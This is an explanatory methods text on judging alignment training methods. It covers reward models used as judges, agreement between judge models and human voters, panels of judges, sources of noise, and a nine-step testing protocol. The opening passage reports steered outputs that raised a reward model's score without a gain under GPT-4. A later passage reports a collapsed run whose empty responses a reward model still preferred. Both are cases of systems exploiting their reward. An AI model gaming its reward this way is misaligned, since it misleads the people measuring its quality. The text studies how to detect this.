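The same paper has a clear case of a gain that appears when the reward model used for steering is also the judge, but disappears with a different judge. When the researchers increased the strength of the original reward in ARGS, the reward model's score kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the steered responses at least as good as the unsteered ones in under 40% of comparisons. Capping the reward at a low value prevented this.

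### When the second scorer is at fault

A low score off the diagonal can mean either that the trained system exploited its own reward model or that the second scorer missed a real improvement. The CARDS table probably contains an example of a missed improvement. With Mistral, ARGS falls from 6.05 to 2.05 under LLaMA's reward model, yet GPT-4 rates it above the unsteered model, 7.57 against 7.05. Claude 3 rates the two about equally, at 7.92 and 7.89. So LLaMA's reward model may be unreliable here, although GPT-4 could also be overrating features that ARGS learned to produce.

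Reading down the columns helps show whether a scorer is poor in general. In the invented matrix, scorer A gave high scores to the improved systems trained with B and C, so its high score for its own system was not due to general incompetence. A column is harder to interpret when every score is low except the one on the diagonal. In this second invented table, A and B give high scores to each other's systems, and C gives low scores to both.

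| Trained with | Scored by A | Scored by B | Scored by C | People, if C is a poor scorer | People, if A and B share a taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **72%** | 61% | 51% | 61% | 50% |
| B | 60% | **70%** | 50% | 60% | 51% |

The three scored columns fit both explanations equally well, and a fourth reward model might only add another score of unknown quality. Human votes can distinguish the two explanations. With 400 votes per system, the standard error is about 2.5 points, small enough to distinguish 60% from 50%.

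A laboratory that can collect fewer votes can ask for them only on prompts where A and C favour different responses. If people agree with A, C is missing real improvements. If they agree with C, A favours something that people don't, and part of the gain of a system trained with A comes from that preference. The voters should be people whose preferences the laboratory cares about, since a crowd that likes long, confident answers will agree with a reward model that scores such answers highly.

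## Changing the judge while the trained models stay fixed

Human votes can show whether a judge and a reward model share a preference that people don't have, but they are slow to collect. A laboratory can first run a cheaper test by saving the responses of every trained system and the opponent to the benchmark prompts, then having several other judges score them. Because the responses stay the same, any change in a method's lead comes from the judge. Han and Kim paid about $157 for 60,000 verdicts from five commercial models.

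Every judge should get the same instructions and see each pair of responses in both orders. Otherwise the scoring procedure changes along with the judge. In the RainbowPO tests, tuned SimPO's lead over tuned DPO almost disappeared when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

### Agreement on single comparisons and on the ranking

Two judges can agree about individual responses or about which system is better overall, and these are different things. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on single comparisons, corrected for luck:

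$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of comparisons on which the two make the same choice, and $p_e$ is the share expected if they chose independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of systems. It equals $(C-D)/(C+D)$, where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

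Suppose people and a judge compare three systems on 100 prompts per pair, with the two responses in random order.

| Pair | People prefer the first-named system | Judge prefers the first-named system | Prompts on which they make the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 62 | 58 |
| B against C | 58 | 61 | 57 |
| A against C | 70 | 72 | 62 |

The judge and people make the same choice on 177 of 300 prompts, or 59%. Independent choices would match about half the time, so kappa is only 0.18. Yet both rank A above B above C, which gives a tau of 1. Their disagreements almost cancel. Between A and B, for example, the judge chooses A on 22 prompts where people chose B, and B on 20 where people chose A.

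A judge can also agree closely with people and still rank two systems wrongly. Suppose people prefer A to B on 52 prompts out of 100, and a judge makes the same choice as they do on 95. If its five disagreements all favour B, B wins by 53 to 47, even though kappa is 0.90. The ranking reverses when the judge's errors lean towards the weaker system by enough to outweigh the real gap. The gaps between methods trained from the same starting model are often small, so a slight lean can be enough.

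### Five judges on 4,000 human votes

*JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues, 2025) ranked 48 judge set-ups by how closely each one's ranking of systems matched a leaderboard based on human votes. Han and Kim summarise the result as showing that a judge's quality on single comparisons can differ from its quality at ranking systems. People often take such results to mean that judges rank systems well even when they are unreliable on single items. Han and Kim tested that belief in a preregistered study, fixing their hypotheses, sample and analysis code before requesting the verdicts they would analyse.

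They took 4,000 comparisons, each with one user's vote, from a public release of Chatbot Arena data collected between April and July 2025. They kept only comparisons in which the user preferred one response. The comparisons cover 33 pairs drawn from nine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

Each judge saw every comparison in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie if it chose different systems in the two orders. Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 with the human votes and a median tau above 0.8 with the human ranking. The table also shows how each judge did on the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes gave a statistically clear winner.

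| Judge | Kappa | Tau | System pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 | Clear conclusions that match people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

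The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median tau was 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. Haiku's ranking nearly matched the human one, and Luna's was close to random. Kappa is a little lower than it might be because the human votes include no ties, so every tie a judge records (12% to 22% of comparisons) counts as a disagreement.

The cheaper Haiku matched Arena voters better than Opus or Sonnet did. Han and Kim point out that this shows only which judge's preferences are closer to the voters'. They add that larger models may put more weight on correctness, but they did not test this.

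Some of the judges' errors clearly favour particular systems. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 points higher than voters did in comparisons with other companies' systems. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this kind of error. The rankings alone would not have revealed it, because with only nine systems, every judge's tau was within the range that randomly placed errors could produce.

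Researchers without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check with the three cheap judges. Conclusions from a single judge were right 80% of the time on average, and conclusions shared by two judges were right 90% of the time, so the check seems to work.

The whole gain came from Luna. When Haiku or Flash-Lite had to agree with Luna, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but 15 of the 23 pairs of systems had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite together were right on 22 of 23, the same as each alone, because both made the same mistake. A researcher who sees two judges agree can't tell which of these situations applies.

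Han and Kim drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons for each pair of systems and checked how often each sample favoured the system that people preferred. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to identify that system reliably for 22 of the 23 pairs with a human preference of at least 60%. Eight of those pairs needed 50 or more human votes.

A judge with a kappa of 0.3 can be more efficient than the people it is supposed to imitate. If 65% of people prefer A on every prompt, a judge that always chooses A agrees with a random voter 65% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.3, and gets the right answer from a single prompt. Its kappa is low because the voters disagree with each other. The other three judges, Sonnet, Opus and Luna, never settled on the human answer for 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts each.

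Han and Kim disclose three changes to their preregistered plan. They dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model from a fourth organisation, because they did not open another hosting account, and they decided this after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They changed the majority-vote rule so that ties and missing verdicts count as abstentions. They also skipped a planned analysis that would have combined judge verdicts with human votes.

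The hypothesis about rankings would have failed even with the missing judge, because a perfect tau from that judge would have raised the median only to 0.78, below the threshold of 0.8. The missing judge could have changed the result on repeating conclusions, which depends heavily on one poor judge. Luna's low agreement might come from its reasoning setting, which was turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning.

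**Differences from a comparison of training methods.** The nine systems in Han and Kim's study came from five companies, and the gaps between them were larger than those usually found between variants of one starting model. On 23 of the 33 pairs, at least 60% of votes went to one system. When Frick and colleagues trained one model with nine reward models, the best resulting model would have won only about 56% of votes against the worst, so no pair would have reached 60%. Smaller gaps make a ranking easier for a biased judge to reverse. But a judge's preference for its own company's models matters less when every variant descends from the same model, unless training has taught some of them that company's style.

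### Papers that scored their own methods twice

Several 2026 papers on alignment have swapped judges on their own methods, and their results range from almost identical scores to reversed rankings.

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.2 3B to emphasise one of four values, such as accuracy or social justice, in answers about climate. They used activation steering, which adds vectors to a model's internal activations while it writes and needs no training. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one. The score is how often the steered answer emphasised the target value more, minus how often it emphasised the other three values more. Correcting for the overlap between the vectors more than doubled this score in the main experiment.

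When GPT-4o judged the same answers that DeepSeek had judged, the best method's scores under the two judges were 15.25 and 15.42 points, although the judges' kappa on single comparisons was only 0.39. The scores are stable partly because each one averages hundreds of comparisons. The subtraction probably helps too, because it cancels the extra wins that a judge favouring steered answers in general gives them on all four values.

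*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple, 2026) provides thinner evidence. Its version of GRPO compares a response's reward with the past rewards of users with similar preferences, instead of those of the other responses in its group. Two judges compared the methods on book reviews (Goodreads) and song descriptions (KGRec), using three versions of the judging instructions. The table gives the new method's win rate over standard GRPO.

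| Dataset | Judge | Minimal instructions | Structured instructions | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Goodreads | Gemma-2-27B | 75.0% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| KGRec | GPT-OSS-120B | 51.8% | 54.6% | 50.1% |
| KGRec | Gemma-2-27B | 52.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |

The new method wins in all twelve cells, and its lead on Goodreads is too large for a modest bias to explain. On KGRec, its win rate falls as low as 50.1%, which is effectively a tie. Changing the instructions while keeping the same judge moved the win rate by up to 7.7 points, more than the largest gap between the two judges.

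The two judges' agreement on KGRec is weak evidence because, with only two methods to rank, they would choose the same winner half the time by guessing. Both judges also saw the reference answer for each prompt, and the training reward measured how closely a response resembled that reference. Swapping the judge therefore can't remove the standard that the judges and the reward share.

#### PolyAlign: one method moves from first to last

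Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) introduced HDPO in *PolyAlign*. It adds a term to the DPO loss that favours responses with the length and style that people use in the same kind of conversation. They compared it with four alternatives on four small models, in English and Chinese, and two judges graded the responses from 0 to 100. For the Chinese version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, HDPO scored 59.8, the lowest of the five methods, with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B as the judge, and 83.3, the highest, with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Both judges put the other four methods in the same order. Qwen3-30B belongs to the same family as the model it was grading, so a preference for its own family can't explain the low score.

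The researchers suggest that general-purpose judges favour a familiar assistant style, and they treat the human ratings as better evidence. People rated 100 responses per method in each language, 25 from each of the four models. The table compares the human ratings for English with the judges' average scores over the same four models.

| Method | People (1 to 5) | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
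| HDPO | 4.81 | 64.0 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuning, with each type of conversation weighted equally | 4.72 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.50 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| No further training | 3.75 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| DPO | 3.30 | 71.6 | 67.2 |

The two judges give nearly the same ranking, with a tau of 0.8. Their tau with the human ranking is 0.0 for Qwen and 0.2 for Llama. Both judges rank DPO well above the untrained model, while human raters rank it below. A researcher with only the two judges would have concluded with some confidence that DPO helped.

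This comparison is rough because five methods give only ten pairs, people rated few responses, and the judges used a longer list of criteria. The human ratings could also be wrong about HDPO's small lead over the fine-tuned models. But the gap between DPO and the untrained model is large in every column, and people and judges disagree about which of the two is better.

#### Welfare-aware preference acquisition: the judges could hardly tell the systems apart

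Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to choose which preference comparisons people should label when the budget covers only some of them. They trained three versions of a small Qwen3 model with DPO, using correct labels for a fifth of the comparisons and a model's guesses for the rest. One version chose that fifth at random, another chose the comparisons on which the model was least certain ("Entropy"), and the third used their own method, WAPA. A fourth version was trained with correct labels for every comparison. Thirteen people ranked the four responses in 96 cases without knowing which version wrote which, and three judges ranked some or all of the same responses. The table gives the average rank, where 1 is best.

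| Evaluator | Cases | Random | Entropy | WAPA | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 2.75 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| DeepSeek | 96 | 2.42 | 2.56 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| Qwen | 32 | 2.56 | 2.55 | 2.56 | 2.33 |
| GLM | 32 | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.39 |

People ranked the random version last and DeepSeek ranked it first, but DeepSeek's results are better described as showing no clear preference than as the opposite of the human ranking. Its average ranks are all close to 2.5, the average that random ranking would give, and its largest gap (0.14) is smaller than the typical chance difference of about 0.19 for 96 rankings. When Ding and colleagues reversed the order of the responses, DeepSeek changed its winner in 42 of the 96 cases.

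The human ratings are a weak reference here too. In the 20 cases with more than one rater, two raters put a pair of responses in the same order 48% of the time, no better than chance. The 0.45 gap between WAPA and the random version in the human ratings is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the study is too small to say much about the other differences.

DeepSeek had done much better on pairs of responses from the original dataset, choosing the one marked as preferred 79% of the time. That did not prove it could rank the laboratory's trained models. A judge needs to be checked on the responses it will score, because responses from similar models may differ more subtly than the pairs in a dataset.

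### Panels of judges

A common remedy for a biased judge is a panel of judges from different companies, whose biases should partly cancel. This works only as far as their errors are independent. If every judge's error has the same variance and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this gives two. Adding more judges would never take it above 2.3, because the limit is $1/\rho$.

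The example matches the title of Kohli's 2026 paper, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. According to Han and Kim, the judges in that paper made strongly correlated errors when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. Han and Kim found something similar. The majority vote of their five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, compared with 0.89 for Haiku or Flash-Lite alone, so a panel can reduce the influence of a good judge as well as a bad one.

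Correlated disagreement with people doesn't by itself show that judges share a bias. Han and Kim's three cheap judges all gave clear verdicts on 2,351 comparisons, and all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of them. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The voter could instead have made an unusual choice that most people would also have disagreed with. Odd individual votes average out when whole systems are compared, and at that level the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23. This suggests that odd votes explain much of the shared disagreement.

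In the Arena team's test, published on 30 September 2026, voters agreed with twelve unanimous judges 60.6% of the time. This result has the same ambiguity. The judges may have always picked the majority view, with about 61% of people holding it. Or people may have split 90 to 10, with the judges backing the majority only 63% of the time. One vote per comparison can't distinguish these explanations, but ten votes on each of a few hundred comparisons would. Votes would split about 6 to 4 under the first explanation and about 9 to 1 under the second. As Han and Kim describe it, the Arena analysis also covers only single verdicts, so it doesn't show how often twelve agreeing judges would rank two systems wrongly.

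When several judges agree that a new method is better, the result doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but it can still depend on a preference they all share. Their agreement is most informative when they come from different model families, are unrelated to the reward model used in training, and have disagreed about other systems, since judges that always agree may be measuring the same thing.

### When to ask people, and how many

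A laboratory needs human votes when its judges rank the methods differently, because the stored outputs don't show which judge is right. It also needs them when the judges agree but there is reason to expect them to share the reward model's preferences, or when the new method changes style, as HDPO does. It always needs votes to claim that people prefer the new model. Votes add little if the claim is only that a method optimises a given reward model better.

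The number of votes needed to identify the better of two systems depends mainly on how close the systems are. The table gives the number needed for a 95% chance that the better system gets the majority, assuming each voter compares the two systems' responses to a different prompt.

| Share of people who prefer the better system | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 30 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 56% | about 185 |
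| 52% | about 1,700 |
| 51% | about 6,800 |

The samples in Han and Kim's study are consistent with this. Of the 23 pairs with a human preference of 60% or more, 50 votes were enough for 22 and 100 were enough for all. The gaps between training methods are often smaller. Frick and colleagues' top two reward models produced models seven Arena points apart, which corresponds to a 51% preference. Their 12,190 votes, shared among twelve models, were enough to separate the best model from the worst but not from the second best.

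So a laboratory should decide in advance which comparison matters and collect its votes on that one. To compare a new method with the strongest baseline, it should show people those two systems' responses side by side. Comparing each system with GPT-4 Turbo would give a less precise result, because the laboratory would have to subtract one uncertain win rate from another.

With 100 human votes on each of several pairs of its own systems, a laboratory can check which judge ranks them in the same order as the human voters, then use that judge for the remaining comparisons. Han and Kim recommend a small labelled set of this kind because collecting more verdicts from a poorly matched judge did not help.

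The laboratory can also use the human votes to estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. According to Han and Kim, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, this correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. If the result carries over to preference votes, detecting a 52% preference would still take at least 850 human votes.

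## Noise, sample size and a complete test

With about 1,700 human votes, a laboratory can tell which of two models people prefer, even if the split is only 52 to 48. But the votes don't show that the winner's training method is better, because retraining both models with another random seed could reverse the order. Scores vary by chance for several reasons, and a large sample of one kind, such as votes, doesn't make up for a small sample of another, such as training runs.

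### Five sources of noise

| Source | What changes by chance | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The order of the training data, the starting values of any new parameters and, in online methods, the responses sampled during training | More training runs |
| Sampled responses | The wording of the trained model's answers to the benchmark prompts | Several answers per prompt |
| Benchmark prompts | Which questions the benchmark happens to contain | More prompts |
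| Judge repeats | The verdict when the same judge sees the same responses again | Repeated verdicts |
| Choice of reward models | Which reward models the laboratory happened to train with | More reward models |

*CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates some of these sources of noise on MT-Bench. For a Qwen model's answers, differences between questions account for 36% of the variance in a single grade, differences between judges for 22%, and new answers to the same question for 6%. The remaining 35% mixes repeat noise with effects that the analysis doesn't separate, such as a judge who is harsh only on maths. Averaging over more questions shrinks every part except the differences between judges, because a generous judge is generous on every question. Those differences largely cancel when the same judge grades both methods.

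### The standard error of a win rate

If a system wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If each prompt is scored as a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and 2.2 points on Arena-Hard's 500. AlpacaEval's standard errors tend to be a little smaller because its judge gives a probability for each prompt. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports standard errors of 1 to 2 points for its metrics.

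A claim that one method beats another depends on the error of the difference. If the two win rates came from separate sets of prompts, the errors would combine to $\sqrt{2}$ times the error of one. But both methods normally answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The laboratory can use this by subtracting the two scores prompt by prompt before averaging:

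$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

| Standard error, in points | 805 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One win rate near 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Difference, without pairing | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Difference, paired, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Difference, paired, correlation 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A correlation of 0.5 means the two methods get the same verdict on three quarters of the prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it adds statistical power without requiring more data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. Most preference-optimisation papers report only separate win rates, so readers have to assume the unpaired error.

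COPO's 0.87-point lead over SELM is about a third of the unpaired standard error. If the comparison is paired and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the lead is half the standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much 62% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size would take about 26,000 prompts. INPO's 9.3-point lead over iterative DPO is 3.7 times the unpaired standard error and 5.3 times the paired one, so the choice of prompts can't explain it.

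Repeated verdicts on the same prompt are not independent samples. Treating Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts on 500 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the true value could be as high as 2.2. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The usual fix is to resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's verdicts together.

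### What an interval over prompts leaves out

In a bootstrap, the researcher draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the 95% confidence interval. Every recalculation uses the same trained models, so the interval doesn't measure how much the score would change if the researcher trained them again.

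Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained each of their models once, with seed 42, and describe their intervals as "conditional on the trained checkpoints". Their best model won 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts, with an interval of 62.0% to 68.6%. This is good evidence that one trained model beats another according to their judge, Skywork's reward model, but much weaker evidence that the result would hold in a second pair of training runs.

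Even with the models fixed, the paper's results differed considerably between two sets of prompts. In the 1-billion-parameter experiments, a rival method called γ-PO won 47.3% of comparisons with DPO on one set of 400 prompts and 54.6% on the other set of 800. Two of the paper's own variants swapped places between the sets, and the paper leaves their order open.

Mahadik and colleagues also trained each DPO configuration once. They used 25 seeds to simulate the search for good settings, but they point out that neither these seeds nor their bootstrap measures the variance between training runs. So "25 seeds" in a paper doesn't necessarily mean 25 trained models. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), a study of reward objectives, reports one interval that holds its three training seeds fixed and a wider one that also resamples them. The paper notes that even the wider interval draws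 on only three observed runs.

### How far scores move between training runs

Published measurements of training noise range from negligible to larger than most claimed gains. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points of accuracy across three seeds per method, much smaller than the new method's lead of 3.9 to 4.6 points over ordinary DPO. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the standard deviation across DPO runs was about 0.006 on AlpacaEval 2. The scale apparently runs from 0 to 1, so this would be 0.6 points out of 100.

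Noise can also depend on the training method. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, includes two runs of Qwen3.5-9B with SimPO and two with KTO. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall, while the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. On the 200 questions about sequences of four events, KTO scored 35.0% with one seed and 41.5% with the other.

The largest effect of random seed comes from supervised fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek and tried to improve its accuracy with new training data. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured until then, and more than twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 points.

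They calculate how many runs per method a comparison needs for a 90% chance of detecting a gap $\Delta$ when runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With a $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point gap needs about 11 runs per method and a 3.2-point gap about 40. COPO's 0.87-point lead would need 10 runs per method even if $\sigma$ were 0.6. INPO's 9.3-point lead needs one run per method if $\sigma$ is 0.6, and five if it is 4.4. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, similarly accepts a single seed for a speed measurement repeated over many batches, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy.

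Three runs give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.1. Three runs are also likely to miss a rare failure. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 73% chance that none of the three will.

Reward model training can also give different results with different seeds. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, one of the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.072 across runs, twelve times that of DPO on AlpacaEval 2. A laboratory that trains its own reward model once and then retrains only the language model therefore doesn't measure this variation.

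### Reward models as a sample

A method that wins with two reward models has been better with those two. A claim that it works with reward models in general is about the ones nobody tried, and its uncertainty depends on how many reward models the laboratory did try. A mixed-effects model expresses this by treating the methods as fixed, because the claim names them, and the reward models as random draws from a larger population:

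$$S_{ijk} = \mu + M_i + R_j + I_{ij} + t_{ijk}$$

$$R_j \sim N(0,\sigma_R^2), \qquad I_{ij} \sim N(0,\sigma_I^2), \qquad t_{ijk} \sim N(0,\sigma_t^2)$$

This is the additive formula from the crossed tables with a third index, $k$, for the training run, and $t_{ijk}$ is training noise. When two methods share the same $J$ reward models, the reward-model term $R_j$ cancels out of the lead. With $K$ runs per combination, the variance of the average lead is

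$$\frac{2\sigma_I^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma_t^2}{JK}$$

plus the noise from the prompts, which all the runs share.

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_I$ is 3 points and $\sigma_t$ is 1.5. Four reward models with three seeds each give a standard error of 2.2, and using 30 seeds each lowers it only to 2.1. Twelve reward models with one seed each take the same 12 runs per method as the three-seed design but give a standard error of 1.4.

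In practice $\sigma_I$ is unknown, and the laboratory has to estimate it from the same few reward models. The 95% interval for the average lead is the mean plus or minus $t \cdot s/\sqrt{J}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the leads and the multiplier $t$ is large when there are few reward models. The table assumes that $s$ is 4 points. Its last column applies when the new method led with every reward model tested, and gives the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all reward models with which the method would lead.

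| Reward models | Multiplier $t$ | Interval around the average lead | Led with all of them: leads with at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ±36 points | 22% of reward models |
| 3 | 4.3 | ±9.9 points | 37% |
| 4 | 3.2 | ±6.4 points | 47% |
| 6 | 2.6 | ±4.2 points | 61% |
| 12 | 2.2 | ±2.5 points | 78% |

A training method that wins with all four reward models tested could still lose with more than half of the others. A laboratory would need to test 29 reward models, and win with all of them, to claim that the method wins with at least 90% of reward models.

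Four reward models can be enough to show a gain when the leads are similar. MaPPO's four leads over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama give an interval of 1.9 to 5.1 points, which excludes zero. COPO's two leads over SELM give a much wider interval of −9 to 12.5 points, which includes zero. All these intervals assume that the reward models are random draws, but laboratories pick ones that are easy to download and known to work, so the conclusion extends at most to similar reward models.

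### A case with several models, datasets, reward models and seeds

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more complete experiments of this kind, and the results show why repetition matters. They tested whether online DPO improves when the developer chooses carefully which response pairs to label. Their selection method, active preference learning (APL), first finds the prompts on which the model is most uncertain. It then picks the pairs whose two responses differ most in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. The baseline picks pairs at random.

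They crossed the two with three small models, several labelling models, and datasets for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They also ran tests with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Their tables cover 162 training runs, with three seeds for each combination. They measured the win rate against the reference model and the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks with right answers.

These are APL's leads over random selection on the harmlessness data, in points of win rate.

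| Labels and scores from | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (a weak reward model) | +22.8 | −1.2 | +18.5 | +13.4 |
| Beaver-7B (a safety reward model) | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 | +7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 | −9.7 |

APL leads in six of the twelve cells and trails in the other six. A paper would have reported a large gain if it had used only DeBERTa, and a large loss if it had used only GPT-5-mini. If the four labelling models are treated as a sample, the average lead is 2.4 points with an interval from −14 to +19, which is too wide to tell whether APL would help with a fifth model.

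Some of the largest leads come from a few failed runs. With Gemma-2B and Beaver's labels, random selection changed benchmark accuracy by an average of −9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Three runs would give those figures if one lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. Oh and colleagues confirm that single seeds collapsed. In the case they trace for this pair of models, average response length fell from 206 characters to zero. Beaver still preferred the trained model in over 70% of comparisons, so the empty responses would have counted as a success without the accuracy check.

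The paper suggests that APL may make training more stable in fragile settings. Its results weaken that idea, because on the general instructions with DeBERTa's labels, Llama lost 9.4 points of accuracy on average with APL and gained 1.1 with random selection. Speed is a stronger argument for random selection, since APL took about 20 times as long per update. Random selection also beat APL by 4 to 7 points with all three GPT-5 models that labelled data for Qwen2.5-7B. But these are three sizes of one model family, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reward models would be.

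The same model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the training reward model and the judge always changed together. APL's lead drops from +13 with DeBERTa to −10 with GPT-5-mini, but it is unclear whether the labels or the scoring caused the drop. Scoring the stored responses from every run with all four models would separate the two effects without further training.

### A complete test in nine steps

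1. Write down the claim before training anything. "Our method beats DPO" could refer to one reward model, to reward models of a certain kind, or to what people prefer, and each needs a different sample. Name the main comparison and the smallest lead that would matter.
2. Choose three methods: the new one, the strongest rival that can use the same information, and a standard method such as DPO.
3. Choose four reward models that differ from one another in known ways, such as the source of their comparisons or their base model. Choose three judges from different families, at least one of them unrelated to every reward model, and another model to select the settings.
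4. Match the prompts, responses, queries and rounds, and give each method the same number of tuning trials. Tune on seeds that the final runs won't use. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found in games and simulated robot control that the best settings can depend strongly on the tuning seed, so a score from a tuning run is likely to be too high.
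5. Train all 12 combinations with three new seeds each. Keep the runs that collapse.
6. Store each final model and its responses to every benchmark prompt, and record the average length and the KL divergence from the reference model.
7. Score every set of responses with every judge, using the same instructions and both orders. Score them with the four training reward models as well, which fills in the cross-evaluation matrix.
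8. For each judge separately, subtract the methods' scores prompt by prompt and average over prompts and seeds, which leaves one lead per reward model. Calculate the mean lead and its interval over reward models, then add the noise from the prompts. Adjust for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs every pairwise comparison and corrects for all of them, including those that an author might prefer not to mention.
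9. Publish the score of every run, the settings tried for each method and the verdict on every prompt.

### What the test costs

Three methods, four reward models and three seeds make 36 training runs. Scoring each run with three judges gives 108 scorings and requires no further training. Using 805 prompts in both orders takes about 174,000 verdicts, which would cost roughly $450 at the average price Han and Kim paid.

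Training can also be cheap for offline methods. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of DPO with LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model at up to $0.0003 per example. At that rate, a run on 60,000 pairs would cost up to $18, and all 36 runs up to about $650. Full fine-tuning and online methods cost more.

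Tuning takes more computing time than the final runs. With 25 trials for each of the 12 combinations, the laboratory would need 300 runs. If it stopped all but the best three trials for each combination 30% of the way through, tuning would take the equivalent of about 115 full runs, still about three times the 36 that produce the results. Evaluation on many benchmarks can also take substantial computing time. Mahadik and colleagues used 29% of their GPU time on it, although that included evaluating intermediate checkpoints.

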